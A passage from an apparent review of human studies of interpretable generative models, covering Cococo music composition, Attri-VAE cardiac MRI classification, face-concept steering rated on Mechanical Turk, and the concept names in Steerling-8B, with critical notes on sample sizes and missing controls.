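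The researchers first interviewed 11 novices, people who had played an instrument but had little or no training in composition, and watched them use an ordinary editor that fills in all the missing music at once. Many felt overwhelmed. One could hear that something sounded wrong but couldn't find the note responsible, and another wanted the model to add one part at a time instead of four. So Cococo also lets users choose which voices and bars the model fills, ask for music more or less like an example, and pick from several alternatives.

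In the main study, these tools increased 21 novices' trust in the AI, sense of control, comprehension and feeling that the piece was their own. These are attitudes, so the result is closer to preference than to a test of understanding. How the participants worked is more relevant to understanding, because some used the tools to find the cause of musical glitches or to explore what the AI could not do.

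Even so, the study gives little evidence about labels. Users got the sliders together with the other tools, so any of them could have produced the benefit. Magenta, a Google project on AI and music, credits the ability to compose bit by bit, which points to the choice of voices and bars more than to the sliders. Magenta also reports in its summary that people understood each part of the piece better, but someone can follow a bass line without knowing how the model wrote it.

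Later studies have looked at more systems but have not closed this gap. Louie, Engel and Huang (2021), in *Expressive Communication*, set out to study better models and better interfaces within one framework, since a better model might help people as much as better controls do. In *Novice Users' Evaluation of Two Multi-track Music Machines for AI-Assisted Music Composition* (2026), 98 novices evaluated two composition systems and found both easy to control and use. The study measured usability, experience and willingness to adopt the systems, but users can find a control easy to operate without being able to predict its output.

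### Heart scans without heart specialists

In medicine, researchers have used tied dimensions to classify disease as well as to generate images. *Attri-VAE* (Cetin, Stephens and colleagues, 2022) trained a VAE on magnetic resonance scans of the heart's left ventricle, its main pumping chamber. The pairwise penalty tied some of the 64 latent dimensions to measurements such as the chamber's volume, its wall thickness and the share of blood it pumps out with each beat, and tied others to the patient's age, gender and smoking. A small classifier, trained together with the VAE, used the latent vector to distinguish people who had had a heart attack from healthy people.

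Most of the interpretability scores were high, at 0.89 to 0.95 for the heart measurements, 0.93 for age and 0.98 for gender, but smoking scored 0.70. Moving the dimensions for volume changed the generated hearts as expected, at least by eye. Moving the dimensions for age, gender or smoking made no visible difference, even though gender had the highest score.

Cetin and colleagues offer two reasons. The first is that the pairwise penalty is poorly suited to yes-or-no properties. The second is that gender and age affect the heart through its size and shape, so if those stay fixed, there may be nothing left in the image to change. The second reason is plausible and would apply to many medical properties. But the encoder receives only the scan, so if it can detect gender, something in the scan must differ. The decoder may be taking that difference from other dimensions, or the change may be too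 subtle to see. Running a gender classifier on the generated scans could have helped distinguish these explanations.

The table shows how often each classifier was right. The 30 people in the first test came from the same collection as the training scans, and the 40 in the second came from a different one. "Radiomics" means numerical descriptions of shape, brightness and texture computed from the scan.

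| Classifier | Same collection | Different collection |
|---|---|---|
| Attri-VAE, heart measurements and patient data | 93% | 55% |
| Attri-VAE, radiomics | 97% | 58% |
| β-VAE with a classifier | 90% | 45% |
| VAE with a classifier | 87% | 53% |
| Radiomics alone, standard classifier | 77% | 60% |

With 30 people, the difference between 90% and 93% is one person, so the first test doesn't show that the tied dimensions improved the diagnosis. In the second test, half the people were healthy, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time, and none of the models did much better. The two collections use different kinds of scan, which probably accounts for part of the drop in accuracy, but the tied dimensions did not prevent it.

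VAE reconstructions of hearts also tend to be blurry. *Attribute Regularized Soft Introspective Variational Autoencoder for Interpretable Cardiac Disease Classification* (2023) keeps the pairwise penalty but trains the encoder and decoder against each other, much like the two networks of a GAN. The encoder learns to tell real scans from generated ones, and the decoder learns to generate scans that the encoder can't tell from real ones. The error on a measure of visual difference designed to match human perception dropped from 0.25 for Attri-VAE to 0.09. The average interpretability score rose slightly, from 0.78 to 0.83.

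This model had three dimensions tied to the volumes of the left ventricle, the right ventricle and the heart muscle. After training it, the researchers gave its latent vectors to a classifier that labeled each heart as healthy or as having one of four diseases. They then used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs, to see which dimensions the classifier relied on. It relied only on the three tied ones. It mainly used the heart muscle's volume to identify a disease that thickens the muscle, and the left ventricle's volume to identify one that enlarges that chamber.

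To recognise an abnormal right ventricle, the new model relied mostly on the right ventricle and the muscle, while Attri-VAE relied mainly on the left ventricle and the muscle. Seeing these names would give a doctor good reason to doubt Attri-VAE's answer, which 64 unnamed numbers would not. The researchers compared the explanations with written disease descriptions that came with the scans, but no doctor took part.

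The classifier was right 58% of the time, against 54% for Attri-VAE and 36% for β-VAE. A method without named dimensions had reached 91% on the same task, and the paper presents the lower accuracy as a trade-off for interpretability. But a standard classifier given the three volumes themselves, measured from outlines of the heart, reached only 60%. So most of the shortfall comes from relying on three volumes, and very little from errors in how the latent dimensions represent them. More measurements might recover much of the lost accuracy.

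In a larger study, *Interpretable Representation Learning of Cardiac MRI via Attribute Regularization*, Di Folco, Bercea and colleagues trained the same kind of model on scans of 5,360 people who reported no heart disease. They tied six dimensions to the three volumes at two moments of the heartbeat. The images were again sharper than Attri-VAE's, with similar interpretability scores (0.85 against 0.88). Separated attribute predictability, the gap between how well the best and second-best dimensions predict a property, fell from 0.40 without the penalty to 0.06 with it. A heart that is large at one moment is usually large at the other, so each tied dimension also predicts properties tied to the others, and a specialist who moved one might well be unsure which volume it was supposed to change.

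Both papers on the sharper model open with the claim that clinicians need interpretability to understand and trust AI. Neither reports a test with clinicians, and Cetin and colleagues leave evaluation by human experts to future work. The medical results therefore cover the models but not yet the people meant to use them.

### Does the face show the concept?

Kulkarni and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays workers for small tasks. The workers had to be in the United States and have over 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%. They saw ten generated faces at a time and clicked every face that matched a word, such as "smiling". Three people judged each set of ten, for five cents per set. The study covered two concepts, smiling and gender, with about 100 images for each combination of concept and method.

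In one half of the study, the faces were ordinary outputs, and the researchers checked whether people agreed with each model's concept predictions. People agreed with 86% of the autoencoder's predictions about smiling and 94% of those about gender. For the concept controller, the figures were 80% and 96%.

The other half tested interventions. The researchers mixed faces that lacked the concept with faces in which they had switched it on, so that workers could not click on every face. The table shows how often the changed faces had the intended concept, first according to a classifier and then according to people.

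| Method | Smiling | Female |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, swap | 65.9% / 77.3% | 17.0% / 17.7% |
| Autoencoder, search | 76.6% / 78.7% | 42.9% / 41.5% |
| Controller, search | 77.4% / 77.4% | 26.9% / 19.9% |

People and classifiers mostly agree, which supports using classifiers to measure steerability. The largest gap, for smiles after a swap, suggests that the classifier was a little strict. However, these percentages rest on few images. They exactly match what 44 to 53 changed faces per cell would give, with three people judging each face, so differences of a few points between methods are not meaningful. The large differences for gender are more reliable, and they show that interventions often fail. After a swap, people saw a woman in fewer than one in five of the faces that should have shown one.

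The study compares only the researchers' own methods. It doesn't include an earlier concept bottleneck, a conditional model or a control without named concepts, so it can't show that named concepts gave better results than an alternative. Kulkarni and colleagues also don't report how often workers clicked on unchanged faces by mistake. If that happened 10% of the time, more than half of the 17.7% for gender could be errors. Lample and colleagues' 2017 test of Fader Networks was more informative because they included a rival method and asked whether the faces looked real.

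The workers' clicks measure control over the requested concept, not understanding, since the workers saw only finished pictures and never moved a control themselves.

### Do the names in Steerling's library fit?

A language model wrote the names of Steerling-8B's 33,732 concepts, and it could have given a fluent name to a group of tags that have little in common. Madsen and colleagues therefore tested the names with people. As evidence of what each concept covers, they used words that are unusually frequent in the passages labelled with it. They ranked the words by lift:

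lift(*w*, *c*) = *P*(*w* | *c*) / *P*(*w*).

If "striker" makes up 0.2% of the words in passages about football but only 0.001% of all words, its lift is 200. A minimum count removed words that were merely rare.

The first phase tested whether these lists had any recognisable meaning. The researchers drew 100 concepts from across the subject catalogue, ten from each of its nine largest branches and ten from the rest. Nine people saw the word lists without the concept names. They named each list and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly its words formed a single concept. The average rating across 303 responses was 3.52, with 55% of ratings at 4 or 5 and 17% at 1 or 2.

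Agreement between raters was moderate, with an intraclass correlation of 0.43. A little under half of the variation in the ratings came from differences between the concepts, and the rest came from differences between the raters. For 53% of the concepts, all the raters agreed on whether the concept was coherent. Many of the concepts are technical, so some of the disagreement may come from unfamiliar words.

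In the second phase, eight people rated how well several names fitted the same list, without knowing where the names came from. The names for each list were the library's own, two that people had written in the first phase, and two wrong ones. One of the wrong names belonged to a nearby concept in the catalogue, and the other to a concept whose name had a similar meaning according to a language model. Nobody rated a name they had written.

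| Name | Average fit, 1 to 5 | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| From the library | 3.98 | 205 |
| Written by a person | 3.50 | 402 |
| Wrong, similar meaning | 2.72 | 205 |
| Wrong, close in the catalogue | 2.08 | 205 |
| Deliberately vague filler | 1.62 | 8 |

The library's name beat a human-written one with a probability of 0.62 (95% interval 0.58 to 0.66). Its advantage was 0.2 points for the least coherent word lists and about 0.5 for the others. Madsen and colleagues take this difference as a sign that the names follow the evidence, since a model that invented plausible names would not be expected to do better on coherent lists. The human-written names may also have been fairly easy to beat, because their writers had only the word list, while the language model was given 50 to 100 of the tags behind each concept.

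The second phase covered only 34 of the 100 concepts, or about one in a thousand of the whole library. A simulation put the statistical power above 0.99 with about 20 fully rated concepts, so a study of that size would almost always detect a difference as large as the one observed. The simulation assumes that the observed difference is the true one, so it adds little to the interval above, and it concerns the average over concepts. The researchers say that the study does not validate individual names, that some concepts need expert raters, and that people judged the names against word lists, not full documents. They recommend further checks for particular subjects or concepts.

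### A good name and a correct prediction

The word lists in this study come from the labelled training text, not from Steerling-8B, so the researchers could have run the same study without training a model. The result supports the names in the library, but it can't show that the model uses a concept in the way its name suggests.

Madsen and colleagues connect the study to the model through concept alignment, a metric in which a language model judges whether a concept's name fits the tokens that the concept favours most. They argue that the study shows that this question is meaningful and supports using a language model as the judge. The first claim is reasonable, but the second is weaker because nobody in the study rated the model's own tokens, and the researchers did not compare people's ratings of names with the judge's.

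Even if a concept's name perfectly matched the tokens it promotes most, people could not predict much of the model's behaviour from the name, because the next word depends on many concepts and on the residual. To test understanding, researchers could show people a passage and its active concepts, then ask which of two changes would follow from removing one concept. As with sliders, only half of the participants would see the names. People may do badly on this test even when a concept is well named. For example, few people who read the name "academic and commercial publishing" would guess that removing the concept makes the model more likely to write "breakpoints".
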